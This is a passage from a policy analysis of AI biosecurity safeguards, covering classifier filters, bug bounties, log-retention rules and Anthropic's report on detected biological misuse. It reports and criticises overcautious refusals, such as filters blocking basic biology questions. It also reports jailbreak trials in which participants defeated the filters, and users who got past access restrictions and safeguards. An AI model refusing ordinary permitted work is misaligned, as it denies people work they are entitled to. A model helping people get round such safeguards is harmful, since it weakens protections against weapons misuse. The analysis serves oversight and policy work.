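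Users can turn off the switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If the biology classifier blocks a request before the model produces any output, the company still bills for it, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A scientist can therefore be charged for a harmless question that the filter blocks by mistake.

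With this fallback, a user whose prompt sets off a false alarm usually still gets an answer, so a company can set a stricter filter than it otherwise could. The protection depends on how much less capable the fallback model is. By August, Fable 5 was falling back to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as less capable in biology and less useful to a malicious user. However, Opus 5 did about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test as Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. The gap may well be larger on long design tasks. If so, the fallback does more to hold back an expert working on something new than a novice who needs practical troubleshooting.

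### Anthropic's published trials

Anthropic first tested a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the guarded model to answer all ten prohibited questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and was expensive to run. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version needed 23.7% more computing. It also raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant.

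In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the revised version for a week, using questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four participants had answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of their methods was universal, and paid the four a total of $55,000. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, which it would not do in normal use.

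Cunningham and colleagues compared that earlier design with three successors. They counted a serious failure of the filters whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
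| Earlier design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computing needed to run filters has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final design would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, so the added computing is no longer a good reason for a large developer to go without a filter.

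It is less certain that the final design is safer than the others. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious failures, and chance alone would produce one or none roughly one time in nine. The final design also received far fewer attempts than two of the others, although people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. Such results can also miss weaknesses. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort.

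Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, based on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% measured in the first paper. But in the newer paper's measurements on real traffic, the earlier design refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop just under a third. Both intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, so it includes any that were dangerous.

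The average refusal rate over all traffic is a poor measure of how often the filter blocks biologists, because most people use chatbots for other things. If one exchange in 100 concerns biology and all the refusals fall there, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that the filter blocks 5% of biology exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no figure.

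### Bug bounties and government tests

Since 2025, OpenAI has offered outsiders money to defeat its biology safeguards. *Bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten chemical and biological questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* offered the same prizes. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and covered the model only in OpenAI's Codex desktop application.

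In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the top prize to $50,000 and made the bounty a continuing private programme, covering GPT-5.6 and later models. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement gives no results from earlier rounds. Without knowing how many people tried and for how long, outsiders cannot tell whether an unclaimed prize means the safeguards held or few skilled people made a serious attempt. Anthropic's figures for hours and attempts are more useful for judging this, even though they include cases where participants defeated the safeguards.

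Both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a method that works across many questions could support a whole weapons project. This priority is reasonable, but someone stuck on a single step may need only one answer. A bounty that rewards only complete success could miss a jailbreak that yields just that answer, though OpenAI says it may pay smaller sums for partial success.

It can also be unclear whether a safeguard has failed. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have got past its safeguards and Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. In the 2025 demonstration, Anthropic itself decided which of the four successful participants had found a universal method. It published its reasons, but a company that defines failure and judges each case has a conflict of interest.

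Government testers are more independent. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both tested versions of the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe, although the paper does not report their findings separately. The British institute also tested Fable 5. Anthropic says the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial period, whereas an outside bounty had found none in more than 1,000 hours. Those results concerned hacking, so they are only indirect evidence about the biology filter, but they suggest that a regulator should be reluctant to accept bounty results in place of its own tests.

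### The cost to legitimate science

Anthropic said at launch that fallbacks affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but a small independent test found a much higher rate of blocking in biology. seconds0 gave the model 120 questions from a standard exam-style benchmark. The filter blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, nine of 15 in college chemistry and eight of 15 in college medicine. It blocked none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With 15 questions per subject the exact rates are uncertain, but a filter that blocks high-school biology more often than virology is not measuring danger very well.

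Journalists at The Verge also found that Fable 5 would not explain mitochondria, the causes of hay fever or how mRNA vaccines work, according to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese report on their test. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from researchers over the rerouting. Anthropic had promoted the model at launch as a tool for drug discovery.

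*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's decision. It argues that Anthropic would not have released the stronger model without strict filters, so the realistic alternative to sending 5% of sessions to Opus was sending all of them there. This seems right about the launch. Biologists could still use the model they had before, and everyone else got a better one. Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

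Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had accelerated parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. In August, the company acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its most capable model was still blocking life-science research tasks. The tenfold figure is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, but a laboratory that could not use the model would lose a substantial benefit even if the real gain were much smaller.

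The company narrowed the filter that month. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Some of the remaining over-refusal is deliberate, because the filter also catches requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones, as a safety margin.

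Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the filter missed before or after the change, so readers cannot tell whether the filter became more precise or partly just more lenient. The company said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. In September, Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

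Complaints have continued. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher writes that an Opus model refused to explain a *k*-mer, a basic genomics term for a short stretch of sequence, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. The situation had improved by September, but Opus 5.5 seemed a step backwards. It refused a research question about preparing patient samples for genetic sequencing, which Opus 5 and all four open-weight models tried had answered. A molecular biologist graded the Opus 5 answer at 75% and the best open-weight answers, one of which cost five cents, at 85%.

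One question and one grader are not enough to rank the models, but the example shows how over-refusal can weaken security as well as science. A biologist who gives up on a filtered commercial model may move to one that nobody monitors, and the company then loses a customer and can no longer observe the work. Companies can reduce this problem by giving vetted scientists a less restricted model, as Anthropic now does with Mythos 5.2.

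### Three forms a legal duty could take

To go beyond present laws, a legislature could require developers to have a filter, to have one that reaches a tested level of performance, or to justify whatever safeguards they choose.

A duty simply to have a filter would be the easiest to enforce. An inspector could confirm that a classifier runs on every channel where the company sells a model, test it with some prompts and examine records of what it flagged. Such a duty need not conflict with customers' privacy contracts, since Anthropic applies real-time classifiers to all traffic, even for customers with zero data retention. But a company could comply with a crude filter that looks for a few keywords, or with one that blocks nearly everything, as Fable 5 did with school biology.

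This kind of rule would also soon become outdated if it specified the technique. A law written in February 2025 around the best published design might have required separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Less than a year later, Anthropic had an alternative that cost about a twenty-eighth as much to run. The law might also have required refusals, which would prevent developers from passing a question to a weaker model instead.

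A performance standard would let companies change techniques freely as long as the results were good enough. A regulator could keep two private sets of questions, one dangerous and one drawn from the ordinary work of biologists, and use them to test the complete system that users receive, including any fallback model. The US government is trying something similar for DNA orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST is to write standards and test protocols for screening by suppliers, and researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. A supplier can compare the sequence in a DNA order with a database of known pathogens, but a dangerous question can take countless forms, and attackers will keep looking for new ones after the test.

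A filter can therefore pass a fixed test and still be vulnerable. The 2025 classifier stopped more than 95% of machine-generated attacks, but participants in a public demonstration defeated it in under a week. Tests by skilled people are more informative, but serious failures are so rare that measuring their rate takes a very large number of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a filter fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. The regulator would also have to define failure in advance, to avoid disputes like the one over Fable 5, and replace its questions as they leaked. The filter would need retesting whenever the company changed it or the model.

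The third option, requiring companies to justify their own choice, is closest to the European Code and would stay current longest, because a company could adopt a better technique as soon as it had one and update its justification. A regulator could check whether the company had run the tests it described, whether its records matched its published figures, and whether the evidence supported its conclusion. Judging the evidence requires expertise, and the AI Office began enforcement with only a small unit for evaluating models.

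Companies may choose the most flattering evidence. Anthropic's 87% and 85% reductions are both real, but one relies on a favourable baseline and the other was reported without a rate of missed dangerous requests. Independent reviewers could correct this if they had access. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, notes that Anthropic gave third parties a version similar to the final model to review other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The critique says such an assessment was warranted because Anthropic's own judgment relied largely on subjective evidence.

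The best option is probably to let companies justify their own designs but require them to include some figures that the regulator chooses. The regulator could set a common test of harmless biology questions, report how many each filter blocks in each field, and have its own experts spend a fixed number of hours attacking every system. A pass mark would be premature now because hardly any published results are comparable between companies. After a few rounds of tests, the regulator would know what a good filter can achieve and could set a minimum that excludes the worst ones.

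## Keeping logs of what users ask

Companies log prompts and answers partly to catch misuse that a filter misses because it checks one exchange at a time. The state laws and the AI Act do not require developers to keep such logs, so retention depends mostly on contracts. Those contracts became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, when Anthropic required a 30-day log for use of its strongest models and OpenAI offered businesses a way to avoid handing one over.

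### What a log adds to a filter

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave a hacking example in which a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Someone preparing a biological weapon might likewise ask about an organism one week and about equipment the next.

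Logs also help a company notice when someone else has started using a customer's account. Anthropic has seen misuse involving stolen business credentials, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually. In biology, the most valuable account to steal would belong to a vetted laboratory with access to a less restricted model. The filter would pass many of the thief's questions because the laboratory's own staff are allowed to ask them, so a sudden change in how the account is used might be the only warning.

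After an incident, investigators can use logs to find out what a suspect got from a model and whether anyone else asked for the same thing. Developers can also use retained traffic to improve their filters. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) lists reducing false alarms among Anthropic's reasons for keeping traffic. Fewer false alarms would help the biologists whom Fable 5 blocked.

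A log's usefulness depends on what it records. OpenAI's terms for its developer platform describe "abuse monitoring logs" that may contain customer content (prompts and answers) and metadata derived from that content, such as classifier outputs. A provider also needs to record which account sent each request, and when. Classifier outputs and account data alone could show that one account had sent 40 questions about the same family of viruses in a month, but somebody would have to read the questions to see whether they came from a vaccine project.

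This limitation is serious because real cases are rare. Suppose a service has ten million users, ten of whom are planning a biological attack, and its monitoring flags nine of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, more than 1,000 for each real case it caught. A company that had kept only scores would have to ignore most of the flags or suspend thousands of innocent users.

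It is also unclear how long providers need to keep logs. Anthropic says that detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security points out that the company does not argue for 30 days specifically. Preparations for a biological attack may take months, so a 30-day window would cover only part of them. That window seems even less adequate for investigating an attack afterwards. If someone stopped using a model in January and caused an outbreak in June, the provider would have deleted ordinary logs by early March. Companies keep flagged content longer, but this helps only if the content was flagged at the time.

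### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

| Customer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Stores prompts and answers; no zero data retention | Stores chats under the user's data settings; no zero data retention |
| Businesses, by default | At least 30 days for the strongest models; other models follow the customer's contract | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs on the developer platform |
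| Businesses approved for zero data retention | Available for other models; temporarily available for Fable to selected customers | Available, but OpenAI can withdraw it for particular models and customers |
| Flagged content | Up to two years | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

The two-year figure comes from *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, which notes that Anthropic also decides what to flag. In 2025, Google's published policy for its Gemini developer platform was to log prompts and answers for 55 days to detect abuse. Large developers therefore already log their ordinary business customers' queries for a month or more. The dispute concerned the minority of customers that had negotiated an exemption.

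Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. Some of its services, including stored files and hosted agents, are not eligible for zero data retention. A laboratory therefore cannot have zero data retention while using an OpenAI-hosted agent for a long analysis.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

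When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it required that it or its cloud partners keep every prompt and answer for 30 days. The original notice, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, extended the requirement to future models of similar capability. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats the company already stored. But the rule overrode businesses' zero-retention contracts for any traffic to the new models, and Forrester reported no opt-out. Businesses could keep the old terms for older models by separating that traffic from traffic to the new ones, which on Microsoft's platform meant setting up a second subscription.

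Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data or use it for anything except safety. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the conversations by default. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and every access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

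Many regulated businesses accepted the argument for monitoring but still could not use the models. If Anthropic held their data, they had to treat Anthropic as a new trusted supplier, notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were not cleared to see them. Drug companies have this problem too, although they are among the customers with the most to gain from a model that is good at biology.

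Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that the data retention requirement led Microsoft to restrict its own internal use of them. Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers at the time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the puzzles.

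Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. It still considered retention essential.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

The main competitor did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a monitoring system for businesses that want zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how it works:

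1. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's software reads related exchanges together and looks for patterns of misuse.
3. If it finds one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate and appeal, and may choose to share the content.

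OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that *The Wall Street Journal* described the announcement as an attempt to win customers unhappy with Anthropic's rule. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was among the first testers.

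OpenAI's commitment to zero data retention is less firm than the announcement suggested. Its current terms let it declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer, after written notice. It then stores the content in encrypted logs, which its staff may not read unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can also have staff read whatever its classifiers flag. This second power, called Safety Retention, seems well suited to biology because it lets the company look closely at one worrying customer without storing everyone's queries. However, it starts only once OpenAI has a reason to worry, and the advance notice could warn a customer who intends harm.

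### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Reuters reported on 20 August that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required logs in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic announced the arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September together with Fable 5.1. Customers can choose independently whether to store the data themselves, use their own encryption keys, and exclude human review by Anthropic. Anthropic does not charge for this, but customers who store the data pay their cloud provider for storage.

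When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the customer's security team looks up the flagged transcripts in its own storage and then reports back to Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

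| Arrangement | Where the content is | Who can read flagged content | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic, or the cloud company on some platforms | Approved reviewers | The content, where its own reviewers read it |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | Customer's cloud account | Customer's staff | What the customer reports back |
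| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | Customer's staff | Category and severity of the alert |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | The flagged content |

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold only the alert. Within two weeks, Anthropic had adopted much the same division. Gogia also observed that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it, which now applies to both companies.

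That is a weakness for biological misuse. A bank's security team knows how to recognise stolen credentials but probably cannot judge a long conversation about virology. A biotechnology company could judge it, but at a small firm the person asking the questions may also receive the alerts. Larger companies have an incentive to explain an alert away, since they could lose access to the model if they confirm it. OpenAI's design protects slightly better against this, because OpenAI learns the category of an alert even if the customer doesn't respond.

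*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that a privacy promise to keep data from a company's employees does not keep it from the company's systems, because software has to decrypt the text to scan it. When that comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which explains more but does not replace an audit.

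### Who can use which model without retention

Anthropic's support page still lists the 30-day minimum as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the three corresponding Mythos models. *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the same from the November developer documentation, which excludes zero data retention unless Anthropic expressly allows it. Willing's headline, which predates some of these models, described a broader change, with Anthropic dropping the requirement for both Mythos and Fable 5.1.

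In December 2026 the position for each group is as follows:

- **Selected businesses using Fable.** Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts eligible organisations, and others can apply. They may use the three Fable models with zero data retention, but only for their own internal applications. The option is temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it.
- **Businesses that use Fable through another company's product.** They can have zero data retention only if the product's maker has agreed terms with Anthropic that allow it.
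- **Mythos users.** The temporary option names only Fable models, so vetted users should expect 30 days of retention unless Anthropic has expressly agreed otherwise.
- **Users of other Claude models, such as Opus 5.5.** Their existing contracts continue, including any zero-retention terms.
- **Approved users of OpenAI's developer platform.** They can have zero data retention on eligible services, subject to OpenAI's right to exclude particular models.
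- **Consumers of either company.** They have no such option.

The treatment of Mythos makes sense for biology because its users have weaker filters, so Anthropic has more reason to watch for patterns in what they ask. But a laboratory doing confidential drug research has to let someone else keep its most valuable questions for a month.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to replace the temporary option. Anthropic opened it to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, and Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported the next day that the first customers had it. It did not yet work on Microsoft's platform. Filling in the request form does not guarantee access. OpenAI planned to start introducing Private Safety Processing in September, and it now offers the system under its terms to approved customers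 who set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. Both systems are therefore in use, but neither company states in its announcements how widely.

Customers on Anthropic's new system still have a log. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly separates where a mandatory copy is kept from whether one exists. Accounts differ on how long customers must keep it. The Stack wrote that customers would apply their own retention policies, but according to the comparison of the two companies, the 30-day requirement continues. If customers can choose a very short period, the system could miss the slow patterns it was meant to catch.

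The temporary option is a bigger concession. Since September, eligible customers have been able to use Fable with no log, though the real-time classifiers still check their traffic. This change came only weeks after Anthropic called retention essential. Anthropic may have judged that large, well-known companies are unlikely to build weapons, which is reasonable, but those companies' credentials are worth stealing. Commercial pressure would explain the decision at least as well.

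### Compulsory records in Europe and China

The EU AI Act's logging duty applies to a different kind of system, those the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

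Helping someone with biology is not on the list of high-risk uses, so this duty does not cover a general chatbot merely because it can explain virology. The logs are meant for checking whether a system works properly and tracing its failures, whereas biological monitoring would be used to detect wrongdoing by users. An event log also does not have to include the text of a conversation.

China comes closer to a general monitoring duty. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to verify users' identities for services such as messaging and publishing. Its 2023 rules on synthetic content require providers to check users' inputs and the results, keep logs, and verify the identity of anyone who publishes through the service. Its generative AI rules from the same year require a provider that finds a user doing something illegal, which would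 clearly include seeking help with a biological weapon, to restrict or stop the service, keep records and report to the authorities.

These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not bind an American developer selling to American laboratories. They are also part of a much wider system of control over online speech. Combining identity verification, stored activity and compulsory reporting would be effective against some biological misuse, but a Western legislature would have to justify each part separately, and courts would probably reject a law that copied the whole system.

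Western banking law is a closer model. US rules against money laundering require banks to keep many transaction records for five years, so that investigators can trace rare crimes among many ordinary transactions. But compulsory storage of chatbot conversations is much more intrusive, because they may contain a patient's history, an unpublished discovery or a private worry, while a payment record has an amount, a date and two parties.

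### Whether the law should set a minimum period

The events of 2026 are the best argument for a legal minimum. Anthropic believed that logging was necessary, adopted it alone, and changed course within three months. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, had predicted this on an earnings call, saying that Anthropic would "see it in the revenue" (quoted in Constellation Research, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*). If every large developer had to keep the same logs, none would lose customers to a less careful competitor. The argument is weaker if customers can switch to open-weight models, which they can run without logging.

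Data-protection law is an obstacle to logging, though a smaller one than some customers suggested. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to retain personal data if they have a legal basis, which a statute could supply, and keep the data no longer than the purpose requires. It does not protect business secrets, although Willing writes that storing proprietary data violates it. In the United States, OpenAI's terms allow hospitals with the right contract to process patient data even when OpenAI retains it, so logging can be compatible with medical confidentiality.

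The harder problem is whether a blanket rule would be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. Those records showed who had contacted whom but not what they said. Later judgments allowed general retention for a limited time in response to a serious threat to national security, and narrower retention to fight serious crime. A law requiring AI developers to store the full text of everyone's conversations, in case a few concerned biological weapons, would be more intrusive than the directive, and European courts would probably strike it down.

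Trade secrecy is easier to accommodate. A company doesn't usually lose legal protection for a secret by storing it with a supplier bound to confidentiality, and storage controlled by the customer reduces the risk of disclosure. Some users would still need an exemption, because a universal retention rule would conflict, for example, with the European Code's protection for independent evaluators' prompts.

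Any log can also leak or be used for a purpose its keeper did not intend. In 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data. A thief might learn more from a biosecurity log than from the model, because the log would gather the most worrying questions in one place, along with any harmful answers that got past the filter, and show which scientists work on dangerous pathogens.

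These objections are strong against storing everything for a long time, but weaker against a narrow rule. The law could require companies to keep only exchanges that an automated check identifies as concerning sensitive biology, using a lower threshold than the one for blocking. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, the first-stage probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Keeping that 5.5% would leave out nearly 95% of traffic but still keep about 100 times as many exchanges as the whole system would flag. Biologists would bear most of the loss of privacy, so the law would also need to limit who may read the logs and for what purpose.

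Such a rule could let a customer store the log, provided that the customer kept it for the full period and could not delete exchanges the software had flagged. A retention period of six months would fit biological preparations better than one of 30 days, although nobody has published evidence for either figure. Investigators who need a particular record for longer could ask for that record alone to be preserved. US law already lets them require communications providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek a court order. A similar power over AI logs would be useful only if the log still existed when investigators made the request.

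## Suspected misuse found in practice and who must be told

Developers sometimes find, through filters and logs, a user whose work looks dangerous, and they then have to decide what to do and whom to tell. The most detailed public account of such decisions is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most involved activities such as hacking, fraud and surveillance, but five involved biological research.

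OpenAI and Google also publish reports on the misuse of their models, mainly about hacking, scams and propaganda. Anthropic said it knew of no other company, in AI or any other industry, that had published evidence that its platform may have been misused for biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls Anthropic's report the AI industry's first known admission of this kind.

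### The five cases

All five cases involved working scientists who had got around Anthropic's restrictions on access from certain countries. The company banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

| Subject | What caused concern | What the classifier did | Did the activity return? |
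|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Proposed work at a military institute that could help the virus spread and evade immunity | Blocked the requests, which led to an investigation | Yes, within days |
| Avian influenza | Early plans for research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Not reported |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | A grant application about how the viruses evade immunity | Did not block it | Not reported |
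| Venoms | A collection of molecules with both medical and paralysing uses | Largely let the work through | Not reported |
| Toxins | Redesign of toxins for a national programme, with vague descriptions in progress reports | Largely let the work through | Not reported |

The chikungunya case is the only one in which Anthropic says what first alerted it. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to be done at a military institute. Anthropic's staff therefore investigated, even though the classifier had apparently blocked every related exchange. They found an unauthorised service that dozens of life scientists were using to access Claude.

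Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks involved, and told government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs, which led Anthropic to infer that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. The operator also sent another company's model some requests that Claude would have refused.

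In the avian influenza case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the riskiest content, so the researcher used older and smaller ones with lighter safeguards. The company estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The filters on the stronger models seem to have limited the help a trained scientist could get, but only because the less protected models were also much less capable.

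The other three cases are less encouraging. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The work on venoms and toxins also went ahead with little obstruction. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules with plausible medical uses. The company banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its regional restrictions, which are much easier to apply than a judgment about the purpose of someone's research.

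Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company did not say how many of the efforts had this potential.

### What the cases can and cannot show

The cases are good evidence that some scientists at state-linked institutions want American models badly enough to evade restrictions on them. They also show that a ban may not last. But they are almost no help in estimating how common biological misuse is, because Anthropic could choose only from what it had detected and picked notable and novel examples rather than typical ones. The 30-day search is somewhat more informative about frequency because it also counted ordinary projects. But it covered users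 already associated with particular states, so the share of worrying projects among all biologists who use Claude is probably much lower.

The cases also provide little evidence about novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI contributed to the threat mainly by helping less-skilled actors. But everyone in Anthropic's five cases was already a scientist. Novices may be rare, the filters may have discouraged them, or the company may have left them out because their attempts were crude.

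Outsiders cannot check most of the account. Anthropic decided which conversations to investigate, judged how much its models had helped, and wrote the summaries. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". Two former US officials read the report before publication, but nothing indicates that they examined the underlying conversations.

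Anthropic also had a stake in the report's conclusions. It uses the cases to argue that developers need to retain data and offer their strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users. It was already doing both, and had lost customers that summer over its retention rule. However, several of the findings are embarrassing to the company. It had little reason to invent an operator who returned within days or a model that drafted a worrying grant application in an hour, so these parts are more credible than its estimates of how little its weaker models helped.

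The evidence for keeping logs is mixed. A real-time classifier flagged the first case, which a company with no logs could also have noticed. But staff had to study related activity to find the service behind the request, and Anthropic says zero data retention hid some of the content. This supports its argument for storing data.

### How experts interpreted the cases

The two former officials who read the report in advance found it alarming. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases were real-world evidence for fears that bad actors were covertly seeking such help from AI.

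Weber's description goes further than the evidence. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to use the chikungunya research to make a weapon. He was still concerned that a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that all the pathogens involved are current public health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Military involvement is also weak evidence, because armies study infectious diseases to protect their own troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence that the country had such a programme.

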